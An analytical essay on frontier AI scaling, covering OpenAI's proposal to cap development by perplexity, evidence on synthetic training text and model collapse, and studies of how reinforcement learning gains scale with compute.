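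thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts that risk reports and audits would stop a company that wanted to get round them. He also asks why Amodei does not say whether he would support a pause that included every country. Anthropic's prospectus states that his call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

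OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2.7 means the model is, on average, as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely ones. Companies would stop at an agreed level until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

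Pachocki published OpenAI's losses on internal company code kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and he expects further major abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

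Pachocki himself lists weaknesses in the measure, including that developers test on different text, that loss does not correspond to any practical task, and that step-by-step reasoning makes models much more able without lowering their loss. Although GPT-5.2 was far more useful than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier, it is barely better on OpenAI's chart. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects that the chart's recent steep improvement is partly an artefact of the measurement. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low score does not prove a model's answers are accurate.

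Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported a loss of 0.819. That figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. For companies with different tokenizers, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token.

The lowest possible loss is also unknown, so it is hard to say how much compute a limit would save. If the corrected Chinchilla exponents held for OpenAI's code, cutting the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 with the same methods would take about 14 times the compute if the lowest possible loss were 0.6, but only about 4 times if it were 0.5.

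A limit on loss would affect demand differently from a cap on compute. Once a company had reached the agreed loss, better methods would let it reach that level again with less compute each year, so its pretraining runs could shrink. It could then use the spare chips for reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers, which a limit on loss would not restrict. Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" could cover some of these uses, but he has not named the other measurements.

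In a September passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Pachocki also wrote that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need for AI that can defend against dangerous AI. He added that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

Binding limits in the United States would need new laws. President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development, but the Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms, and some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee to coordinate AI policy. Investors were already considering whether tougher regulation and more obstacles to construction would slow the building of data centres.

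## Can other data replace public human text?

Even if developers can get the chips, power and money for larger training runs, they may run short of public human text within a few years. This shortage matters only if nothing else can replace that text. The three possible substitutes are text written by models, private text such as messages and chats, and video, images and audio. Developers have tested model-written text far more than the other two.

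### Three ways to make synthetic text

The simplest way is to have a model rewrite the content of existing web pages in another form, such as an encyclopaedia article or a list of questions and answers. In an example from Yu and Xiong (2026), *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, the model turns a sentence stating that the American military developed the Delphi method in the 1950s into a question about the method's origin, followed by the answer.

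Developers can also have a model write textbook chapters, or exercises with solutions, from only a topic or a few keywords. The model has no source page to work from, so its facts come from what it learned earlier, including any mistakes.

The third way is to keep only the outputs that pass a check. The model writes many answers, and the developer discards programs that fail their tests and solutions with the wrong result. This works best in fields with firm rules. Nicola Jones reported in Nature in December 2024 that AlphaGeometry, an AI system for geometry problems, trained on 100 million synthetic examples and no human demonstrations.

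### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic text is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse with each generation. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter Meta model on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then had it write a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block in the articles, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset and repeated the process, with each model writing the dataset for the one after it.

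The first model's perplexity on real articles fell from 115 to 34 after it trained on real text. Models trained on generated text did 20 to 28 points worse. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Rare material disappears first because every dataset is a finite sample. Suppose one page in a million mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly generates half a million pages to train its successor. There is about a 61 per cent chance that none of those pages mentions the disease, in which case neither the successor nor the models after it can learn about it.

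In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues discarded all the original text after the first round, which no developer has reason to do. When they kept a random 10 per cent of it in each round, performance fell only slightly. They also fine-tuned one small model repeatedly rather than pretraining any model from scratch.

### Adding synthetic text to real text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep the old data as they add model-written text. They pretrained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of children's stories. In each round, the newest model wrote as much text as the original collection contained. When this text replaced the previous training set, the loss on test stories rose round after round. When it was added to everything collected so far, the loss stayed level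 or fell. More text alone was not enough to prevent the decline, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the replacement text grew just as fast but left out the original stories.

A simple linear model shows why. Suppose the first model's estimate of the truth has a squared error of 1. The second model trains on the real data plus an equal amount of the first model's output. It inherits all of the first model's error and adds a new one, but the new error affects only half its data, so it adds 1/4 to the squared error. The third model adds 1/9. The total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit to other statistical models.

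| What each new model trains on | Squared error at model 10 | Squared error at model 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the previous model's output | 10 | 100 |
| Only the previous model's output, in growing amounts | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| The real data and all earlier output | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The bottom row never falls below 1, so in this model synthetic data do little harm but never help. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a study in which accumulating synthetic data gave a poorer final model than real data alone. Results were worse for images than for stories. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues generated faces, the error rose slowly even though they kept the real photographs in the training data, and details such as glasses disappeared.

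*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proves for a regression model that larger training sets can stop helping even if only 1 per cent of the data is synthetic. As the dataset grows, an extra error remains, roughly equal to p² × m, where p is the synthetic share and m measures how far the synthetic data differ from the real data. That error is 1/900 as large at a share of 1 per cent as at 30 per cent, so a developer could train for a long time before noticing it. The theory assumes that synthetic text is a flawed copy of real text, and leaves out the possibility that a model learns more from a rewritten page than from the original.

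Part of the dispute is about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions across 28 papers. Some count any increase in error as collapse, while others require error to grow without limit, so two teams can disagree about whether the same chart shows collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic versions unrealistic but the loss of rare material a real threat. Schaeffer also worked on the 2024 experiments with added data, so this is not an independent assessment of them.

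Developers cannot fully control how much synthetic text they use, because the amount on the web is growing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) attributes about four-fifths of the increase to sites on the edge of the web, which have few links to well-connected sites. The most central sites have the least synthetic text, so a crawler that favours them will collect less of it. The rest is hard to detect because detection software looks for patterns of style and makes mistakes.

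### What rewriting gains

Rewriting experiments test whether a model can learn more from a changed version of a text, a question the collapse theories leave out. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They made the synthetic data with a 7-billion-parameter model, which rewrote web pages in a clear encyclopaedic style or as questions and answers, and wrote textbooks from outlines.

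Rewritten text alone was no better than web text, but a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets. The best share of rewritten text was about 30 per cent. Textbooks alone gave a much higher loss. The comparison used unfiltered Common Crawl pages, so some of the speed-up may come from cleaning that a good filter would also have done.

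Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared rewritten text with a well-filtered web collection. They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. Training on the filtered web text gave an average score of 13.77 across 12 benchmarks.

| Form of the rewritten text | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half web text |
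|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Mixing in rewritten text helped every time, and the best share was between 60 and 80 per cent, about twice what Kang and colleagues had found. The gap may be because Kang's team measured loss on ordinary text, while Niklaus's team used benchmarks, some of which resemble the rewritten formats. Rewriting text as tables raised the score on a reading-comprehension test by 18.7 points but lowered it on a test of everyday common sense.

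Rewriting can also make poor pages useful for training. In the same study, models trained only on pages with low educational ratings scored 8.83, and models trained only on the best pages scored 11.82. Replacing half of the best pages with rewritten poor ones raised the score to 12.99. *From Data to Device* (2026) reports that a German model trained only on rewritten low-rated pages did about as well as models trained on pages that were better to begin with.

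In the forecast of when text runs out, only 10 to 40 per cent of web text counts as usable. If rewriting made all the rest usable, the stock would grow by a factor of 2.5 to 10. The forecast has training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, so the larger stock would delay the shortage by one to two and a half years.

The cost of generating synthetic text would be modest. Niklaus and colleagues produced 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 GPU-hours, using a model with only 1.7 billion parameters to rewrite text. At that speed, generating 300 trillion tokens, as many as the estimated stock of human text, would take about 9 million GPU-hours, or $18 million at $2 an hour.

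### How far rewriting stretches scarce text

Those studies had plenty of web text available, but two others deliberately limited the supply. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, trained a 300-million-parameter model on only 200 million tokens of real text, repeated as many times as helped. They then had another model rewrite each page up to 32 times. Adding the rewrites lowered the loss on ordinary web text from 3.55 to 3.41, the gain they would have expected from 1.48 times as much real text. The benefit had nearly levelled off by 32 rewrites. Inserting explanations of how each part of a page leads to the next raised that multiple from 1.48 to 1.80.

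Yu and Xiong gave their models a tenth of the text that the Chinchilla rule recommends. They used reinforcement learning to train a rewriting model, rewarding good prose, faithfulness to the source and content that the main model had not yet learned. Whenever the main model stopped improving, they updated the rewriter and produced a new batch. Measured by benchmark scores, the rewritten text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much fresh text as plain repetition was, though benchmarks may favour rewritten formats more than loss does.

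If these gains held for frontier models, they would postpone the shortage as follows:

| Method | Multiple of real text | Delay if training sets grow 2.4-fold a year | Delay if they grow 1.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 rewritten versions of each page | 1.48 | 5 months | 1 year |
| Inserted explanations | 1.80 | 8 months | 17 months |
| Yu and Xiong's adaptive rewriting | 3.4 to 5.2 | 17 to 23 months | 3 to 4 years |

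These gains may not carry over to frontier developers. The rewriting models in both studies had already trained on far more text than the models they were helping, so some of the gain may be knowledge passed from one to the other, as in distillation. A frontier developer has no model that has trained on far more text than the one it is building. Kim and colleagues argue from further tests that their gains do not come only from this transfer, but they did not limit the rewriting model's own training to the same small set of text.

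*It's All Training* (2026) describes a 600-million-parameter model trained entirely on synthetic text built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. It beat a model of the same design trained on web data by more than ten points, even after the web-trained model had received post-training. Yet its synthetic dataset, SYNTH, scored only 10.03 in Niklaus's comparison, well below filtered web text. The two results come from different tests, and a small model that answers questions well can still be poor at general language.

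### Why a model's own output can help

If a model writes text using only what it already learned, the text contains no new facts about the world. Training on that text can still improve the next model, because it changes three things about the data.

Rewriting text may help models partly by varying how each fact is worded. A model that has seen a fact once, in the middle of a long paragraph, may fail to produce it when asked directly. Several versions of the same fact give it practice in connecting different wordings. Kim's experiment supports this explanation, since rewriting lowered the loss on ordinary web pages as well as on tests that resemble the rewritten text.

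Generating text also lets a developer choose the mix of training data. The web contains a great deal of advertising and relatively few worked solutions, so a developer can generate more step-by-step maths, or more text in a language with few web pages. A careless choice can make the data too uniform. When Niklaus and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen 3 for maths problems, 7,619 of 10,000 outputs began with the same word. A rival model followed the instructions less closely, but its output was more varied, and models trained on that output performed better.

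The last is correctness. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in five, and a checker accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 5 per cent of wrong ones. Of the answers it accepts, 83 per cent are right, so the next model can train on much better answers than the first one usually gives. The improvement comes from the checker, which supplies information the model did not have. If the model is right only once in a hundred attempts, just 16 per cent of the answers the same checker accepts are right.

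*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that this kind of selection prevents collapse. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which verified synthetic answers beat unverified ones by a wide margin and in some settings beat the full set of human-written answers.

### What developers disclose

Synthetic text is now a normal part of pretraining. For example, the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mix of 20 trillion. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, of which about 6.5 trillion were rewritten web text, 1 trillion were multilingual and 800 billion were code. If all of this went into the mix, synthetic text made up about 40 per cent of it.

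Other reports also describe synthetic data. In *Motif 3* (2026), web pages are the largest part of the 12.5 trillion tokens, and synthetic question-and-answer pairs are among the supplements. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes synthetic code reviews, explanations and translations between programming languages for a model trained on 10.6 trillion tokens. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers 8.2 trillion tokens, describes two pipelines for producing synthetic data, one starting from existing texts and the other from topics. Some text that developers count as web text may also be synthetic, because Nvidia's widely used Nemotron-CC collection includes about 2 trillion rewritten tokens.

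Leading closed developers disclose less. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) claims that xAI and Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, have used substantial computing to rewrite text, and that OpenAI highlighted synthetic data as a key innovation in GPT-5. DatologyAI sells data services, so it benefits if other developers adopt these methods.

Small experiments can mislead developers here too. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a Russian model from Yandex, describes methods that helped in shorter training runs but did not always help in a full one. One was adding extra versions of factual text, which is close to what the rewriting studies recommend.

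### Private text and records of use

A lot of human writing never reaches the public web. In the Nature feature, Pablo Villalobos, who led Epoch AI's forecast, estimated that private sources such as WhatsApp messages and transcripts of YouTube videos hold about another quadrillion tokens. Much of this text is repetitive or of poor quality, and he thought that even if one developer could use all of it, it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

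No developer can use all private data, because it belongs to many companies and their users, and each company has its own rules. Zoom's terms rule out training AI on customers' calls, while the transcription service Otter trains on transcripts after removing identities. Meta uses audio and images from its virtual-reality headsets. Private messages also carry legal and privacy risks that public pages do not, since a model may repeat parts of its training data. Some public text is also becoming harder to collect. An audit by Shayne Longpre of MIT and his colleagues found that site owners restricted less than 3 per cent of the tokens in the most-used high-quality web sources in 2023, and between 20 and 33 per cent in 2024.

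AI companies also have records of how people use their models. OpenAI stated in 2024 that its models generated 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year, roughly the size of a large training set. But almost all of that is model output, with the same limits as other synthetic text. Users contribute questions, corrections and signs of whether an answer worked. A user who reports that a suggested repair failed, for example, supplies a fact that did not come from the model. Shumailov and colleagues expect data on real interactions with models to become more valuable as generated text fills the web. OpenAI's figure measures only volume, and it is still unclear how much such records improve general language ability.

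### Video, images and audio

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a person would need 170,000 years to read the 10 trillion tokens used to train a modern language model. He argued that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data by looking around. But the comparison counts raw data, and most of what the eye receives changes little from one moment to the next. LeCun was arguing that language alone will not produce human-level AI, which does not mean that video can replace text in teaching a model to write.

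Developers can extract text from other media. A.X K2's pipeline uses a vision model to recover Korean text from PDFs, and speech software can transcribe recordings. An hour of speech at 150 words a minute is about 11,000 tokens. A site that received 500 hours of video every minute, all of it continuous speech, would add about 3 trillion tokens a year, or 1 per cent of the estimated stock of human text. Transcripts are useful for conversation and spoken instruction, but they add little to the total.

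Training directly on sound has worked poorly so far. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) found that the language ability of models trained on raw audio grows up to a thousand times more slowly with compute than that of models trained on text. Much of the audio signal concerns voices and background noise, and the model has to work out the words before it can learn from them. Images and video have a similar problem, since a picture of a street scene takes far more data than the 50 words that might describe it.

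Fei-Fei Li of Stanford sees untapped data in health care, the environment and education. Villalobos accepted that models transfer some learning between types of data, but he was not very hopeful that specialised scientific records would help language models. Such records may still be worth collecting for models that work in those fields.

### The human text that developers still need

Synthetic text mostly removes the need for human writing in bulk. Developers can rewrite poor pages instead of finding good ones, and can generate endless practice problems in mathematics and programming where software can check the result. Each training run then needs less human text, which serves more as a source of content and variety. Evidence from small models suggests developers still need a large share of human text, because models trained only on synthetic text usually perform worse.

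New facts have to come from outside the model, because rewriting existing text cannot supply the result of an unpublished experiment or what a company changed in its accounts last month. Rare skills are also hard to synthesise, since a model that has seen few examples produces few good ones, and a filter cannot select good answers the model never produces. Developers who want a model to repair an unusual machine or handle a difficult negotiation will need people who have those skills.

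Developers also need a way to check whether replacement data is correct. Tests can check a program, but a historical explanation or a medical judgement needs a source or an expert, and a model used to check its own work may miss its own mistakes. Text written before AI models became common remains valuable because developers know that people wrote it.

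## Does reinforcement learning keep paying for more compute?

In reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable answers, the model generates its own training data, so the supply grows with the compute the developer uses. Much of the progress in frontier models since late 2024 has come from this method. The size of future training runs therefore depends partly on how long more RL compute keeps improving models.

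### How attempts become training data

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. A model with 8 billion parameters received maths problems in batches of 48 and attempted each problem 16 times. Each attempt could use up to 12,288 tokens for reasoning and 2,048 for the solution. One group of GPUs generated the attempts, a program scored them, and a second group of GPUs adjusted the parameters.

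The adjustment depends on how each attempt compares with the others on the same problem. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. That often happens when problems are too easy or too hard:

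| Share of attempts the model gets right | Chance that all 16 score the same |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.003% |
| 10% or 90% | 19% |
| 5% or 95% | 44% |
| 1% or 99% | 85% |

Khatri and colleagues got better results when they permanently removed any problem the model already solved at least 90 per cent of the time. As a model improves, its developer therefore has to keep finding harder problems, which someone has to write.

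Even a well-chosen problem yields little information for the compute used. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, and the model may have written 14,000 tokens to get it. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. At a loss of 0.69, a little below what OpenAI reported for GPT-4 on code, each token carries one bit on average, so 14,000 tokens of text carry about 14,000 bits. RL also uses about 10 operations per parameter for each token, against 6 in pretraining. On these figures, RL yields roughly a 24,000th as much information per FLOP. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, puts the ratio at less than a ten-thousandth. The comparison overstates pretraining's advantage, because most of its bits concern the choice of words, while the one bit from RL concerns whether the model can do the task.

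Even so, developers used little compute for RL at first. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with RL compute equal to 3.75 per cent of the compute it had used for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. RL compute has since grown very fast. OpenAI used more than ten times as much of it for its reasoning model o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

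OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and five months later it released GPT-4.5, a much larger model without reasoning training. Each whole-number generation of GPT had used around 100 times the training compute of the one before. Outside observers estimate that GPT-4.5 used 10 to 15 times the training compute of GPT-4, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably meant it to be GPT-5.

GPT-4.5 got a cool reception. People who had been astonished by GPT-4 saw a smaller improvement this time, and OpenAI withdrew the model from its developer API within months. Defenders pointed out that it solved far more real programming problems than the original GPT-4. This is a fair point, because by then users were comparing GPT-4.5 with cheaper models trained to reason, which beat it on many practical tasks.

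Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods also let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training would give the same performance, reducing the total cost from $202 million to $22 million.

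OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI gives several reasons why it probably didn't. RL on a large model is slow and expensive because the model has to generate all the attempts it learns from. OpenAI would also have needed many experiments to get the training right, and it may not have had enough good tasks. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, although Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

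The saving applied only to the final training run. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI's compute spending on research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI's total demand for compute therefore rose even though demand per training run fell, partly because of the experiments needed to make RL work.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be brief. It cites an estimate that compute for reasoning post-training grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, a developer that starts with RL at 1 per cent of its pretraining compute would reach 10 per cent after four months and 100 per cent after eight. From then on, each further increase in RL would raise total training compute almost in proportion. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that this growth could not last much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.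 It acknowledged that a shortage of good text or of RL environments could prove it wrong.

### What is public about 2026 models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but has not published its training compute, so Epoch AI's forecast remains untested. Anthropic has not published a figure for Claude Opus 5 either. The best figure for a large 2026 model is about 10²⁵ FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by the compute rule, and it covers only pretraining.

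Other developers have published comparisons of compute use without totals. Meta claimed in April 2026 that the methods behind its Muse Spark model reach the same capabilities as its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. This means less compute for a given level of ability, but it doesn't show how much Meta spent on Muse Spark. Meta updated the model four months later. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*, quotes the company as saying that it had "significantly scaled up training compute on coding tasks" and widened the range of training environments. Meta gave no amount, but the increase fits Epoch AI's forecast.

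### Ord's calculation

Toby Ord reached a gloomier conclusion in November 2025 by measuring the slopes on OpenAI's charts. When the company announced o1, it published two graphs of the model's score on the AIME maths exam, one showing the score rising with the compute used for RL and the other with the compute used to answer each question. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic and spanned a factor of 100.

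A hundredfold increase in the compute used for answering raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent, roughly half the slope. At that rate, a 60-point gain from RL would need around 4,000 times the compute. Ord's rule of thumb is 10,000 times, which is supported by a later chart showing that a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute across the training of o1 and o3 raised the score on a version of AIME from 26 to 88 per cent.

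On a logarithmic axis, scores rise half as steeply with RL compute as with inference compute, so multiplying RL compute by x gives about the same gain as multiplying inference compute by √x. Ten times the RL compute gives about the same gain as three times the inference compute, and 10,000 times the RL compute about the same as 100 times the inference compute. Ord checked this by comparing models. With ten times o1's RL compute, o3 matched o1's scores using about a third as many tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other tests, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-5's RL compute, so that comparison cannot confirm the rule.

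RL looks even less efficient when compared with pretraining. Ord cites two studies which estimate that 100 times more pretraining compute, the usual increase between GPT generations, improves a model about as much as 1,000 times more inference. By the square-root rule, matching that improvement through RL would take about a million times more RL compute.

Developers could accept such terms while RL was a negligible part of the budget. In July 2025 xAI showed a chart, without numbers, suggesting that Grok 4 had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. Once RL and pretraining use equal compute, the next tenfold increase in RL multiplies the cost of the whole run by 5.5, because the total goes from 2 units to 11.

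The table follows this arithmetic, with pretraining fixed at 1 unit. The last column uses Ord's exchange rate for a simple comparison between more RL and more tokens per answer. Tripling the tokens used on every answer gives the same gain as ten times more RL, but adds twice the current cost of serving the model. RL is cheaper when serving costs over the model's life exceed the figure in that column.

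| RL compute | Whole training run | Increase over the row above | Serving cost at which RL becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times | 0.045 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times | 0.45 |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times | 4.5 |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times | 45 |

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost around $500 million. If half of that was RL, the RL cost $250 million. A tenfold increase in RL would add about $2.3 billion and pay for itself if serving the model cost more than $1.1 billion. Another tenfold increase would add $22.5 billion and pay for itself if serving cost more than $11 billion. A company of OpenAI's size in 2025, which spent billions of dollars a year serving customers, could easily justify the first increase but would struggle to justify the second. Heavier use would make the second easier to justify.

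Ord predicted a similar limit. He expected that another 10-fold or 100-fold increase in RL might bring "another jump or two" in reasoning beyond GPT-5, after which the easy gains would end. A jump equal to a whole GPT generation would take a million times the compute. He calculated that, for Grok 4, this would require xAI to replace every GPU in its data centre with five new data centres of the same size, and to use five years of the world's electricity. He concluded that most further progress from reasoning would have to come from longer and more expensive answers.

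### Amodei and other critics

Dario Amodei gave the opposite impression in early 2026. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel noted that pretraining had well-known public scaling trends and that RL had no publicly known law. Amodei answered, "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training." He said other companies had published results in which scores on maths contests rise with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic saw this on a wide variety of tasks. He gave no figures, and his company was trying to convince investors of its further growth.

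Amodei's claim and Ord's calculation conflict less than they seem to, because Ord also found, on OpenAI's charts, that scores rise with the logarithm of compute. The two men differ over how much each tenfold increase in compute raises the score, and knowing that the curve has the same shape doesn't settle that.

Amodei's better argument is that RL will generalise more as its tasks become broader, as pretraining did. GPT-1, he recalled, learned mostly from fiction and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad scrape of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it for. He thinks RL is going through the same change, from maths contests to code and then to many other kinds of work. If so, a curve measured on one maths exam understates the benefit of more RL. Patel asked why companies were building environments to teach models particular office programs if the models would soon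 learn to use them on the job. Amodei replied that the purpose was to help models generalise and that Anthropic did not aim to cover every skill.

Readers who replied to Ord online found a gap in his explanation. If RL gets a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining, its curve on a logarithmic axis shifts to the right but keeps the same slope. For the slope to be shallower, RL has to become less efficient as training continues. One possible cause is longer attempts. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of the steps, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. That alone would halve the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. One critic also suspected that developers had been reusing too few tasks,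 and guessed that with more tasks RL would scale noticeably better than Ord estimated, though still worse than pretraining.

Another objection is that Ord's exchange rate holds only where more thinking could have produced the same result. A weak model that thinks for 100 times as long still reaches a plateau, which RL may raise. Nobody expects GPT-4 to match GPT-5 by writing more tokens. Ord accepts part of this, since he argues that the main benefit of RL has been to make long reasoning useful at all, with chains of thought about 30 times longer in his example. But on his account the developer then pays for both the RL and every long answer.

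### Measured curves

Charts from company launches are a thin basis for either position, and researchers have since measured RL curves directly. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to do so. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, to the compute spent, C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling the score approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B is how steeply the score climbs. The score follows an S-shaped curve when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis. For their best recipe B was about 2, so a run has made 20 per cent of its gain at half of C_mid, 80 per cent at twice C_mid and 99 per cent at ten times C_mid.

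From the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with the 8-billion-parameter model, the team closely forecast its score at 100,000 hours. But because of the ceiling, nearly all the gain from training one model on one set of problems comes within a fairly narrow range of compute, and running longer adds little beyond that. The 10,000-fold increase on OpenAI's charts must therefore have involved more than repeating the same training, presumably new tasks, better methods or stronger starting models.

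Developers can raise the ceiling. Storing the numbers in the model's last layer more precisely raised it from 52 to 61 per cent in one comparison. Allowing attempts of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher final score, so capping attempts to save compute can lower the ceiling. Starting from a larger model helped most. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute.

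*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measures how pretraining affects the gains from RL in chess, where small models take little compute to train and a program can check every move. The researchers pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then ran RL on chess puzzles. Within the range they tested, each tenfold increase in RL compute added a fixed amount to the share of puzzles solved. That amount grew with the logarithm of the pretraining data, so a model with more pretraining gained more from the same RL. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5 to 32 per cent as total compute increased. In a language model with 1 billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, longer pretraining also led to steeper gains from RL.

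If this holds at the frontier, spending on one stage raises the return on the other, so Ord's exchange rate is not constant. A developer that scales up only RL will see returns fall faster than one that scales up both stages. Scaling up both also costs more, which suggests that training runs will get larger.

Maths problems and chess puzzles are unusually tidy, and gains from RL may be harder to forecast on other tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on maths and another on maths plus some code, then tested both on other subjects too. An S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well. The team could tell them apart only by continuing to 350 steps, which took nearly twice the compute. The model trained on maths alone stayed close to the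 straight line, while the other levelled off. Forecasts held up well for maths but poorly for coding and planning. A company whose results have followed a straight line so far therefore can't be sure that they won't soon level off.

Some of the gains came at the expense of other abilities. Training on maths always improved maths, but identical training data could raise scores in another field for one base model and lower them for a second. The model also used fewer ways of solving each problem, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. It succeeded more often on the first try, but on many maths tests it solved fewer problems than the base model when both had 1,024 tries at each. On a planning task that the base model rarely solved on the first try, however, RL raised first-try success from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and success within 1,024 tries from 34 to 51 per cent. In the chess study, too, RL reliably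 raised first-try success, while more pretraining often did more for success within 16 tries. RL therefore looks like a poor substitute for pretraining when a developer wants to widen the range of problems a model can solve.

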